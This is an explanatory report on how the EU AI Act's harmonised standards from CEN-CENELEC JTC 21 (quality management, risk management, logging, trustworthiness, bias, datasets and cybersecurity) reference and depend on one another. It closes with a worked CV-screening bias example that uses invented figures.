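# How the EU's AI quality, risk and conformity assessment standards connect with the other JTC 21 standards

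## The AI Act standards and the groups that write them

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, which include systems for critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement. The provider of such a system is the person or organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Providers must make their systems meet the essential requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also run a quality management system under Article 17, and they or an outside body must check conformity as set out in Article 43.

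The Act sets out these duties in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 writes these standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC founded the committee in June 2021. In *Harmonised standards for the AI Act in the European and OECD context*, Hallensleben (2025), who chaired the committee, counted about 200 experts working directly in it and more than 1,000 others in national committees across some 25 countries.

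### What a harmonised standard does

This division of labour predates the AI Act and comes from the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common approach to product safety law. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that legislators write only the essential requirements into the law, and industry experts specify them in voluntary technical standards.

Logging illustrates the difference. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, turns that requirement into steps (the prefix prEN marks a draft European standard, EN an adopted one). In the May 2026 text, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, a provider first decides how much traceability the system needs for its intended purpose, then works through a table of questions about the hazardous situations it has identified.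 One question is whether the resulting harm would be irreversible. If it would, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, a rule that nobody could derive from Article 12 alone.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. Using one is voluntary, but there is a strong legal incentive to do so. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof, because public authorities then have to disprove conformity. A provider who doesn't follow the standard has to demonstrate conformity without that presumption.

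Adoption by CEN and CENELEC does not by itself produce that benefit. They adopted EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's application as a harmonised standard to 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 in the Official Journal. For the three months in between, providers could buy and follow the standard but gained no presumption of conformity from it.

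In its 2025 request for the standards, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to the essential requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A harmonised standard shows what it covers in Annex ZA, a table at the back that matches its clauses to articles of the law. A standard cannot be cited in the Official Journal without this annex, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to help outsiders follow the committee. If the Annex ZA of a logging standard lists only Article 12, a provider who follows every clause gains no presumption under Article 10, on data, even if some of the logged events concern data quality.

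The Commission's request refers to a presumption of conformity for Articles 9 to 15, but EN 18286 supports Article 17, which places a duty on the provider's organisation rather than a requirement on the system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity with Article 17, and the Commission has cited it. However, the wording of the request still leaves unclear exactly what a court would presume.

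### Normative and informative references

The standards often refer to one another. A normative reference makes some or all of the cited document part of the standard's own requirements, while an informative reference adds no requirements.

The second clause of the logging draft lists three normative references: the quality management standard, the risk management draft prEN 18228, and ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging. It introduces them with the usual wording, that "some or all of their content constitutes requirements of this document". A provider therefore cannot claim conformity without also meeting the parts of those three documents that the logging standard cites as requirements.

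The logging draft defines "integrity" as the property of accuracy and completeness, and a source note credits the definition to ISO/IEC 27000, a vocabulary for information security. This note is an informative reference. The definition is in the logging draft itself, so a provider does not need to buy ISO/IEC 27000 or comply with it. Bibliography entries are also informative references.

If a normative reference includes a year, only that edition applies; otherwise, the latest edition applies, including any amendments. All three references in the logging draft have a dash in place of the year because the referenced documents were still unfinished in May 2026. National experts were therefore commenting on a draft that took some of its binding content from texts that could still change.

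Annex ZA fits this scheme awkwardly. It is officially labelled "informative", which is correct in that it requires nothing of a provider, but the legal value of all the other clauses depends on it.

### Five working groups and their documents

JTC 21 has five working groups. Working Group 1, the Strategic Advisory Group, plans and coordinates. Working Group 2, on operational aspects, covers the quality management, risk management and conformity assessment that a provider's organisation has to carry out. Working Group 3, on engineering aspects, covers data, bias, event logging and the evaluation of language and vision systems. Working Group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, covers the trustworthiness framework (the prEN 18229 series), ethics and fundamental rights. Working Group 5 writes the cybersecurity standard together with the telecommunications standards body ETSI, the EU cybersecurity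 agency ENISA and JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee for cybersecurity and data protection.

The table lists the main documents. Most of the numbers and titles come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg. For drafts, the table gives the AI Act article that matches the draft's subject, but what the finished standard covers will depend on its Annex ZA.

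| Document | Subject | AI Act article | Working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | 2 |
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management system | 17 | 2 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment framework | 43 | 2 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | 3 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | 12 | 3 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework: logging | 12 | 4 |
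| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness framework: transparency | 13 | 4 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness framework: human oversight | 14 | 4 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Trustworthiness framework: accuracy | 15 | 4 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Trustworthiness framework: robustness | 15 | 4 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | 15 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating natural language processing systems | 15 | 3 |
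| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | 5 |

*AI Conformity assessment framework*, a project record from the German standards body DIN, confirms the conformity assessment draft's number and its assignment to Working Group 2. The record describes procedures for both routes under Article 43: internal control by the provider, and assessment with a notified body (an outside organisation designated for the purpose).

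The AI Act's articles do not correspond one-to-one with working groups. For Article 12, Working Group 3 handles the international logging standard, and Working Group 4 wrote the European standard that refers to it. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) treats the two standards as a division of labour. For Article 15, Working Group 3 covers methods of measuring how well vision and language systems perform, Working Group 4 covers accuracy and robustness in general, and Working Group 5 covers security. The draft standard on bias covers bias that arises from an algorithm's design as well as bias in the datasets that Article 10 regulates, according to ETUC's newsletter of February 2026.

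Working Group 4 split up and renumbered the trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, during 2026. In February it still had two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1 and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), records a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight, registered in March. By the end of May, Part 1 covered only logging, and by July Part 2 covered transparency and Part 3 human oversight. In August DIN opened projects for a Part 4 on accuracy and a Part 5 on robustness. A reference to "prEN 18229-2" therefore means accuracy and robustness if it dates from before the spring of 2026 and transparency if it is later, so any standard that still cites Part 2 for accuracy and robustness now points to the wrong subject.

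### How the committee coordinates the work

The work starts from the Commission's request, which has ten subjects:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through logging
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after a product is on the market
- conformity assessment

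The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. After the Act became law, it issued a new request, C(2025) 3871, and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) shows that the committee's leadership had expected the revision to add sustainability and generative AI, but the Commission's published list still has ten subjects and includes neither. Most of the standards missed the second deadline too. By then, legislators had postponed the obligations for high-risk systems through an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's recitals, published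 on EUR-Lex, refer to the delayed preparation of the standards.

Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as counsellors but do not draft. At the plenary meeting of November 2025, they confirmed that the Commission would assess every requested standard before it goes to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft. The Commission reviews each standard again after publication, before deciding whether to cite it. These checks cover how each standard fits the law, while the task of making the standards fit each other falls mainly to Working Group 1.

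Its first tool was the "architecture of standards", which detailed how CEN and CENELEC would answer the request. ETUC's May 2024 newsletter reported that national bodies had voted on it, several with comments. The newsletter also described the trustworthiness framework as central and said that every other standard would have to refer to it for consistency. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes the framework as an entry point to more detailed standards on data, robustness, cybersecurity and other topics. That plan was for a single document. The framework now has five parts on five timetables, so another standard has to name the part it needs and can only rely on that part once it exists.

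The committee also had to decide early how much to take from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, and by default it took a lot. A dashboard from August 2024, annexed to ETUC's September 2024 newsletter, lists less divergence and faster delivery as the reasons. The committee adopted some finished international standards unchanged, such as the one on AI terminology, and developed others in parallel, with ISO/IEC in the lead, including ISO/IEC 24970 and ISO/IEC 23282. It declined joint development for risk management and trustworthiness, citing the specific European context.

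The newsletter gives no more detail, but the Commission's account of a related case suggests what the concern was. The Commission asked for a new quality management standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, did not match what the Act requires. The European risk draft reflects the same concern by defining harm to include interference with fundamental rights as well as injury to health. Writing the central documents in Europe let the committee follow the Act closely, but it also produced a mixed set, in which European standards built on the Act's concepts depend on international standards written for readers worldwide.

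By December 2025, Working Group 1 had a technical coherence forum because its members expected inconsistencies, gaps and overlaps between the groups' documents. The forum's tasks were to collect technical issues that cut across groups, find terms that projects used differently, and work through concrete examples of how a provision in one standard leads to a provision in another. The last task is the hardest to do from a plan because it requires reading the clauses side by side.

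For users of the standards, the group is preparing a technical report, prCEN/CLC/TR 18347, on how the harmonised standards relate to each other and to the Act. DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* dates the start of the project to 17 October 2025. According to its scope, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, the report is informative, contains no guidance or requirements, and gives no presumption of conformity. A provider could use it to understand how the standards fit together, but not to prove compliance to an authority. The Commission had reviewed a final version by February 2026, ahead of a public enquiry, and the Luxembourg data sheet still listed the report as under development in July.

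## The quality management standard and its links to the rest

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 before any other AI Act standard. The full enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is public, but national standards bodies sell the adopted text. DIN (2026) charges from 149.80 euros for the German version. The clauses described below come from the October 2025 draft, and the adopted standard may differ.

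In ordinary quality management, quality includes what customers expect, but the draft limits it to characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this surprises many people who are unfamiliar with regulatory quality management. Under this definition, a hiring system that satisfies recruiters still has poor quality if it lacks the logs that Article 12 requires.

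EN 18286 also takes its structure from Article 17 instead of the usual pattern for management system standards, according to *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body. In BSI's comparison, neither ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, nor ISO/IEC 42001 provides the compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. For data management, ISO 9001 has no equivalent, and ISO/IEC 42001 has only optional controls.

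If quality means compliance with the Act, a quality management system has to deal with risk, data, logging, accuracy and security, which are the subjects of the other standards. Annex B of the draft, which explains how the documents relate, therefore gives quality management a "central and overarching role". Yet the draft has no normative references (clause 2).

### How a provider chooses its measures

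Clause 4.4 explains how the draft manages without them. It requires the provider to have a strategy for regulatory compliance, which covers the quality management system itself, data management, serious incidents, monitoring after the product is on the market, and the essential requirements. For each essential requirement, clause 4.4.3 lets the provider choose one of four approaches or combine several:

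- harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal
- common specifications, which the Commission itself adopts in an implementing act
- other standards
- other technical specifications or solutions, including the provider's own

A provider that uses cited standards or common specifications only has to document which requirements it meets that way. Under the other two approaches, the provider has to list in the technical documentation the requirements that no harmonised standard or common specification fully covers, justify the measures it uses instead, and include objective evidence that the system meets every requirement. A provider that uses a cited standard has the same duty if the standard covers a requirement only in part. The draft gives the example of a maker of AI-enabled fall detectors that uses a technical solution it developed itself, after an in-depth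 risk assessment of that use.

This freedom comes from Article 17(1)(e) of the Act, which requires providers to state which technical specifications they will apply and, where they don't apply the harmonised standards in full, how else they will comply. A quality management standard that made all the other standards compulsory would have been stricter than the Act.

When CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, no provider could yet use the first approach for risk, data, logging or accuracy. They announced it as the first standard in support of the Act, so the Commission had no finished standard on those subjects to cite. Providers could work from drafts, but this gave them no legal advantage. The May 2026 risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has a cover warning that it may change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard. A provider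 that follows the draft still has to justify its measures and supply the evidence.

Whichever approach the provider chooses, clause 8.3.2 requires it to translate the regulatory requirements into explicit features for designers to work with. These "AI system requirements" must be complete, unambiguous, verifiable and free of conflicts with each other. For example, a provider that uses its own method for human oversight of a hiring system might require that a recruiter can reverse an automatic rejection before the applicant receives it. The provider would then specify this feature in the technical documentation and test the system against acceptance limits set in the test plan. The steps are the same when the method comes from a harmonised standard, so the draft can describe them without requiring any particular standard.

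### The links clause by clause

The verb largely determines how binding a link to another standard is. In these standards, "shall" expresses a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, gives the "shall" requirements as its example of the clauses a provider must follow to gain the presumption of conformity.

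**Risk management.** Clause 8.1 requires a risk management system for each AI system throughout its life cycle. prEN 18228 "can be used for this, in whole or in part", but it is not mandatory. A provider can use the draft's method for identifying hazards, evaluate them in its own way, and still conform to clause 8.1 if the result meets the Act.

The draft also mentions prEN 18228 in several clauses that contain requirements, which makes those references look stronger than they are. For example, clause 9.3.2 requires the provider to review the consequences of changes to an AI system in accordance with a risk management system that meets regulatory requirements. The reference, "See prEN 18228", is a separate sentence, so any risk management system that meets Article 9 would satisfy the requirement.

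The definitions are a closer link. The quality management draft copies seven of them from prEN 18228, the risk draft, including those of harm, risk, severity and fundamental rights. They therefore apply to everyone who uses the quality management standard, even providers who never open the risk draft. But a copied definition stays the same when the original changes. The two drafts can also word a term from the Act differently. The quality management draft defines "intended purpose" as the use intended by "the organization", while the May 2026 risk draft uses "the provider", as the Act does.

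**Accuracy.** Clause 8.4.1 requires the provider to test whether each AI system meets its specifications, using documented procedures and suitable acceptance limits. It refers to prEN 18229-2 for "further information" on testing accuracy. This reference is informative, so the provider can choose its own accuracy measure and limits, as long as they suit the intended purpose.

**Data and bias.** Clause 8.5 requires systems and procedures for nine named data operations, from acquisition and labelling to aggregation and retention, and for any other operation on the data before the system goes on the market. It also requires processes for planning, preparing and decommissioning data. It doesn't set a test for whether a dataset is good enough, and it doesn't refer to prEN 18284, on datasets, or prEN 18283, on bias.

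Annex B.3 describes clause 8.5 as directly connected to the dataset standard and the bias standard. The annex is informative, so this connection adds no requirement, and a provider that only follows clause 8.5 doesn't have to use either standard. According to the annex, the dataset standard makes normative references to the bias standard, to support the parts of Article 10 on finding and correcting bias. A provider that chooses the dataset standard under clause 4.4.3 therefore also has to meet parts of the bias standard.

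The quality management standard cites ISO/IEC 24970, the standard on logging, in two clauses. The mention in clause 9.1.1 is in a note about tracing versions of a system, and notes in a standard cannot add requirements. Clause 9.4.4 requires the provider to implement logging "as appropriate" to support monitoring after the product is on the market, but refers to ISO/IEC 24970 only for further information. The provider therefore doesn't have to use ISO/IEC 24970 to decide which events to record.

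The link on supplier security is the weakest. Clause 9.2.4 recommends that providers communicate their requirements to suppliers, where applicable, including on the use of security by design principles, and refers to the cybersecurity draft prEN 18282. The clause uses "should", so this communication is optional. Under other parts of clause 9.2, the provider must have procedures to ensure that supplied products, components, data and services meet the specified requirements, and must monitor its suppliers' performance.

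Some links that a reader might expect are missing from the clauses. The AI system requirements must cover transparency and human oversight, but prEN 18229-1, the part of the trustworthiness framework that dealt with them in October 2025, appears only in Annex B and the bibliography. The two standards on evaluating language and vision systems appear only in Annex B. The annex describes the one on language systems as critical for demonstrating accuracy and robustness and points to clause 8.4.1, which doesn't mention it.

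Annex B also separates primary standards, which are expected to have an Annex ZA, from supporting standards on bias, logging, and language and vision systems. The Commission cannot cite a standard that has no Annex ZA, so a provider could not use a supporting standard without one under the first approach in clause 4.4.3. The provider would have to use it through a primary standard that refers to it, or treat it as an "other standard" and supply the evidence.

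### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA in CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft covers three provisions of the Act. The main one is Article 17(1), and the annex's table matches at least one clause of the draft to each of its points, (a) to (m). The other two are the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up technical documentation, and Article 72, on post-market monitoring.

The table marks Article 17(2) as "not covered". Under that paragraph, providers implement their quality management systems in proportion to the size of their organisation. The draft's introduction allows for this, but a small provider that simplifies its procedures cannot rely on the presumption of conformity to show that the simplification is acceptable.

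Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 don't appear in the table. A provider that follows every clause of the standard is presumed to manage quality as Article 17(1) requires, but not to have a representative dataset or an accurate system.

Article 17(1)(g) makes risk management part of the quality management system. In the entry for this requirement, clause 8.1 covers it "subject to use of a risk management system compliant with Article 9". The quality management draft has no method for achieving that compliance, so the provider has to show it by other means, the easiest of which would be a cited version of prEN 18228. The reference in clause 8.1 is formally optional, but a provider that uses its own risk method has to prove that the method meets Article 9 before it can benefit fully from this entry.

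The presumption also applies only to the clauses listed in the table. The table omits several, including clause 9.1 on deployment, which has a note on ISO/IEC 24970, and clause 10 on performance evaluation. A provider still has to follow the omitted clauses to conform to the standard.

The annex also lists Article 17 under the heading "Essential Requirements", although the draft's definition places those requirements in a different section of the Act. It names the Commission's 2023 request as the basis for the work but doesn't mention the 2025 request.

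### What the design gains and costs

Not making the risk draft, prEN 18228, a normative reference in clause 8.1 of EN 18286 mainly saved time. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 about two months after the risk draft was ready for enquiry. With that reference, the first finished standard would have taken requirements from a text on which national bodies were still commenting. The logging draft has this problem with its three normative references.

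The design also suits providers that already have a quality management system. The draft mentions medical devices, where ISO 13485 is the usual quality management standard, and encourages manufacturers to build the new requirements into their existing processes. They would have more to change if the standard also prescribed particular methods for risk, data and logging.

The drawback is that conformity to EN 18286 reveals little about the methods a provider used. A provider that uses the European standards throughout and one that uses only its own methods could both conform, but an assessor would have to examine the second provider's methods one by one.

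Combining the two is harder than clause 4.4.3 suggests. Suppose a provider develops its own risk method, as clause 8.1 allows, and then chooses the harmonised logging standard for Article 12. The logging draft's normative reference to prEN 18228, the risk standard, would make parts of that standard binding on the provider. This would partly remove the choice that the quality management standard leaves open, and clause 4.4.3 does not mention the restriction.

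The draft leaves providers to resolve such conflicts. They have to make sure that their AI system requirements don't contradict each other, and clause 10.2 recommends that their periodic reviews consider new or revised harmonised standards. This makes quality management central as a process, because providers choose all their methods through it. But it doesn't make the methods compatible, so a provider that combines several standards has to check their compatibility itself.

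### Faulty references

Many of the draft's references to other standards are wrong or outdated. The table compares them with the draft's bibliography, the committee's list of documents and the May 2026 contents of CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft.

| Place in the October 2025 draft | Reference | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Annex B.3, conformity assessment | prEN 18284 | This is the dataset standard; the conformity assessment draft is prEN 18285 |
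| Annex B.3, data and bias | Bibliography entries 13 and 14 | These are standards on system life cycles and power quality; the right entries are 15 and 16 |
| Table B.1 | "Trustworthiness Part 1", twice | The second entry is Part 2 |
| Clause 9.3.3 | prEN 18288, 5.2 | The number is evidently a slip for prEN 18228, whose clause 5 no longer has subclauses |
| Clause 8.4.2 | prEN 18228, 5.2.4, on risk evaluation | Risk evaluation is now in clause 7 |
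| Clause 9.4.5 | prEN 18228, 5.6, on risk management review | The review is now in clause 11 |
| Introduction and definition of fundamental rights | prEN 18228, Annexes D and F | Annex D now concerns evidence for risk acceptability criteria, and there is no Annex F; fundamental rights are in Annex C |
| Clause 8.4.1 | prEN 18229-2, on accuracy | Part 2 now covers transparency |

The source notes for the seven borrowed definitions have the same problem. They give numbers such as 3.19 for "risk", while the May 2026 risk draft groups its terms and numbers them 3.1.1, 3.1.2 and so on. The draft also refers twice to its own clause 4.6, which doesn't exist.

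Proofreading should have caught the wrong standard numbers and the repeated "Part 1". The outdated clause numbers are more excusable, because the risk draft changed after October 2025. Even though Working Group 2 writes both documents, it could not keep its references current while both were changing.

None of these errors changes what a provider has to do, because all the references are informative. If the references were normative, the same errors would have left requirements that pointed to the wrong document or to a clause that no longer existed, which is a further argument for the group's design. The errors do make the draft harder to use, since a reader who follows Annex B to learn how an assessor will use the quality management documents ends up in a standard about datasets.

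The adopted text may have corrected the slips, but its timing made the outdated references hard to fix. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* says the formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. At that point, the risk draft was only just ready for enquiry, and Working Group 4 was still splitting up the trustworthiness framework. Any clause numbers that EN 18286:2026 cites from the risk draft could therefore change again when Working Group 2 deals with the enquiry comments.

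## The risk management draft and the technical standards

EN 18286 does not prescribe a risk management method. The risk management draft, prEN 18228, offers one that builds on product safety practice. For example, CEN-CENELEC took the term "risk management file" from EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

The draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It includes damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure when that damage can affect any of these. The draft excludes risks to the provider, such as a lawsuit or a lost contract. ETUC's February 2026 description was broader and included impacts on "organisations, markets and society at large", but a revised scope was awaiting approval at the time.

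### From acceptability criteria to post-market review

The provider first decides how much risk is acceptable. Clause 4 covers a policy for setting acceptability criteria, the criteria themselves, a risk management plan and a file for the records. The provider needs criteria for each residual risk (a risk that remains after the provider has taken measures) and for the overall residual risk.

These criteria have to be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two providers of similar hiring tools can therefore set different limits and both conform. They still have to take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft describes as accepted good practice, so a provider would struggle to defend an error rate far above what comparable products achieve. Annex C discusses criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, where providers rarely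 have the accident statistics that a machine manufacturer can use.

Risk analysis (clause 6) starts from the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider then links each hazard to a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a possible harm. For an AI-enabled fall detector, the hazard might be a model trained mostly on younger people's movements. In the risk scenario, the model misses a slow fall. The hazardous situation is an older person lying injured without an alarm, and the harm is that the injury gets worse. The provider estimates how probable and severe that harm is, then evaluates the risk against its criteria (clause 7).

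Under clause 8, testing follows a written test plan and can include tests in real-world conditions. Article 9(8) of the Act requires providers to define their metrics and probabilistic thresholds before testing, so they can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

If a risk is unacceptable, the provider applies the hierarchy of risk control in clause 9. Article 9(5) of the Act lists the measures: reducing risks through design, mitigating those that remain, and giving information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The provider then verifies its measures and evaluates the remaining risk. Under clause 10, it considers all the residual risks together, since several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Clause 11 covers a review of the risk management. Clause 12 covers the information the provider collects before and after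 release and how it responds.

### The reference to prEN 18229-1

Unlike the quality management draft, the risk management draft (prEN 18228) has a normative reference, to the logging draft (prEN 18229-1). A provider that wants to combine prEN 18228 with its own logging method may therefore have to follow parts of the logging standard anyway. The logging draft also has a normative reference back to prEN 18228.

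The circle exists because a provider needs to know the hazardous situations before it can decide which events to log, and it then uses the logs to see how often those situations occur.

However, the reference is out of date. It uses the former title of Part 1, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although the logging draft of the same month covers only logging. The reference doesn't specify which requirements depend on Part 1, but the clause headings suggest two likely places:

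- Clause 9.1, on the hierarchy of risk control, because information for deployers and human oversight both reduce risk. In that case the reference now leads to the wrong document, since transparency has moved to Part 2 and human oversight to Part 3.
- Clause 12.2, on collecting information, because logs are an obvious source. In that case the reference still works.

Adding references to Parts 2 and 3 would fix the first problem but make the risk management standard depend on two more timetables. The renumbering has also become confusing. In the German register, DIN lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness" but gives an abstract about transparency.

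If Part 1 is published after the risk management standard, some of that standard's requirements will be in a document that providers can't yet buy. Working Group 2 could wait for Part 1, copy the necessary text into prEN 18228, or make the reference informative. The reference has "20XX" in place of a year, so the committee still has to choose between citing one fixed edition and citing the latest one. If it cites the latest, later changes to Part 1 could change what the risk management standard requires.

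### What the technical drafts supply

prEN 18229-1 helps the provider turn its hazardous situations into a list of events to record. It also covers events that may indicate a substantial modification of the system and events for post-market monitoring, and the provider has to keep reassessing the list.

ISO/IEC 24970 adds common logging capabilities and an information model. According to VDE, the German electrotechnical association, the model includes a sample data structure that providers can adapt. Smith traces the division between the two standards to the 1991 Vienna Agreement, under which ISO leads where technical experts already agree and CEN works alongside it or builds on the result.

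The human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, has a clause on integration with risk management. DIN's contents list shows that the clause covers the risk scenarios, the time available to react and the choice of measures. The three categories of measure are retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. A recruiter can review a rejected application the next day, but someone supervising a machine may have only seconds to react. The draft also covers functions for disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and testing for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system's output too readily.

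Work on accuracy and robustness is further behind because their separate projects only began in August. The standards on evaluation methods can fill part of the gap. ETUC reports that ISO/IEC 23282 explains how to select, implement and interpret measures for systems that process language, and that it includes requirements on the resources used in testing. prEN 18281 is the counterpart for computer vision.

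The dataset draft prEN 18284 defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. As convenor of Working Group 3, Davenport (2025) outlined the June 2025 version in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. That version treated raw data and annotations separately, and for both it referred to the bias standard on removing bias and to the cybersecurity standard on poisoning.

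The bias standard, prEN 18283, explains how to assess bias and how to reduce it or its impact. The dataset standard makes normative references to it, which is appropriate because a dataset can be complete and correctly labelled and still reproduce discriminatory decisions. With these references in place, a delay to the bias standard would also delay the dataset standard.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers attacks specific to AI:

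- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes
- confidentiality attacks, which extract sensitive information such as training data
- attacks that exploit flaws in a model

iTeh Standards' copy of the draft has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of these attacks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft doesn't cover ordinary IT security.

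### Links back to risk management, and who sets the limits

The table compares how the technical drafts connect to risk management and what they offer for setting limits. The entries for bias and datasets come from Davenport's June 2025 outlines and the published scopes.

| Draft | Link to risk management | Help with setting limits |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Normative reference to prEN 18228 | Questions that determine the level of traceability |
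| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Clause on integration with risk management | Limits on residual risk when deployers implement the oversight |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Meant for use with a risk management system | Common logging capabilities |
| ISO/IEC 23282, language systems | None in its scope | Methods for choosing and interpreting metrics |
| prEN 18283, bias | Clause on interaction with risk management | Measures of bias |
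| prEN 18284, datasets | Indirect, through the bias standard | Metrics for dataset quality |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | No normative references, but its results can feed into the overall risk process | Criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate |

The scopes and outlines describe metrics, methods and criteria but no numerical pass marks. The bias draft also leaves part of the definition of unwanted bias to the provider and deployer. Its scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, covers bias they don't want "according to their specification of the AI system".

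A good argument for this approach is that the standards apply to every sector, and an error rate that is tolerable in a tool that sorts job applications may not be tolerable in one that controls a power grid. The drawback is that a provider can follow all the technical standards and still have to justify each of its limits. Most of that work falls under clause 4.4 of the risk management draft, so the quality of the whole assessment depends heavily on how well the provider sets its criteria.

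### Shared terms and overlapping duties

The drafts largely agree on the main terms because they copy them from the Act. The risk management and cybersecurity drafts both define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. But iTeh Standards' copy of the cybersecurity draft also defines "cybersecurity risk" as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and a note describes the result as harm to an organisation. The risk management draft excludes that kind of harm. If attackers steal a provider's model, that is a cybersecurity loss, but the theft belongs in the risk management file only if it could hurt people, for example by revealing applicants' personal data.

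"Control" also has two meanings. In the cybersecurity draft, it means a measure that limits the consequences of an attack rather than preventing it. Risk control under Article 9 includes prevention, so a security team and a risk team could use the same word for different sets of measures.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) cites prEN 18228, the risk management draft, as the source of its definition of "verification", but the two definitions no longer match. The 2025 definition has a note listing ways to verify measures against fundamental rights hazards, including consulting affected people and asking independent experts. Working Group 2 had removed this note from prEN 18228 by the May 2026 draft.

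The two drafts also overlap in what they cover:

| Subject | Quality management draft | Risk management draft |
|---|---|---|
| Management duties | Clause 5 | Clause 4.2 |
| Competence of staff | Clause 7.2 | Clause 4.3 |
| Post-market monitoring | Clause 9.4 | Clause 12 |

A provider can usually use one set of procedures for both. For example, it could keep one record of staff training and use one complaints process to inform both post-market monitoring and the risk review.

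Management duties may be harder to combine. Under the quality management draft, if the quality management system covers only part of an organisation, "top management" means the people who run that part. The risk management draft defines the term as those who direct the provider "at the highest level" and drops the notes from the ISO definition it adapts. So in a large company, the head of the AI division might be able to approve the quality policy but not the policy for risk acceptability.

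### An example: screening CVs

This example uses invented numbers throughout. A provider develops a tool that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for interviews. Before testing, it sets three acceptability criteria:

- The selection rate for women must be at least 0.90 times the rate for men.
- The shares of qualified women and qualified men who are shortlisted must differ by no more than 5 percentage points.
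- The tool must classify at least 84% of all applicants correctly.

**Hazard and risk estimation.** The provider trained the tool on past hiring decisions, in which recruiters often rejected people with career breaks. The hazard is that the model has learned this pattern, which affects more women than men. The hazardous situation arises when a qualified woman applies to an employer that uses the tool, and the harm is losing an interview through discrimination. The provider rates the severity as high and has to measure the probability.

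**Bias measurement.** The provider tests the tool on 1,000 women and 1,000 men whose CVs it didn't use for training. Independent recruiters have judged 300 people in each group to be qualified. The tool shortlists 180 women and 300 men, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60. It shortlists 80% of the qualified men but only 50% of the qualified women. For every 10,000 qualified women, about 3,000 more miss the shortlist than if the tool shortlisted them at the same rate as qualified men. The risk is unacceptable, even though the tool is 85% accurate and would have passed a test of accuracy alone.

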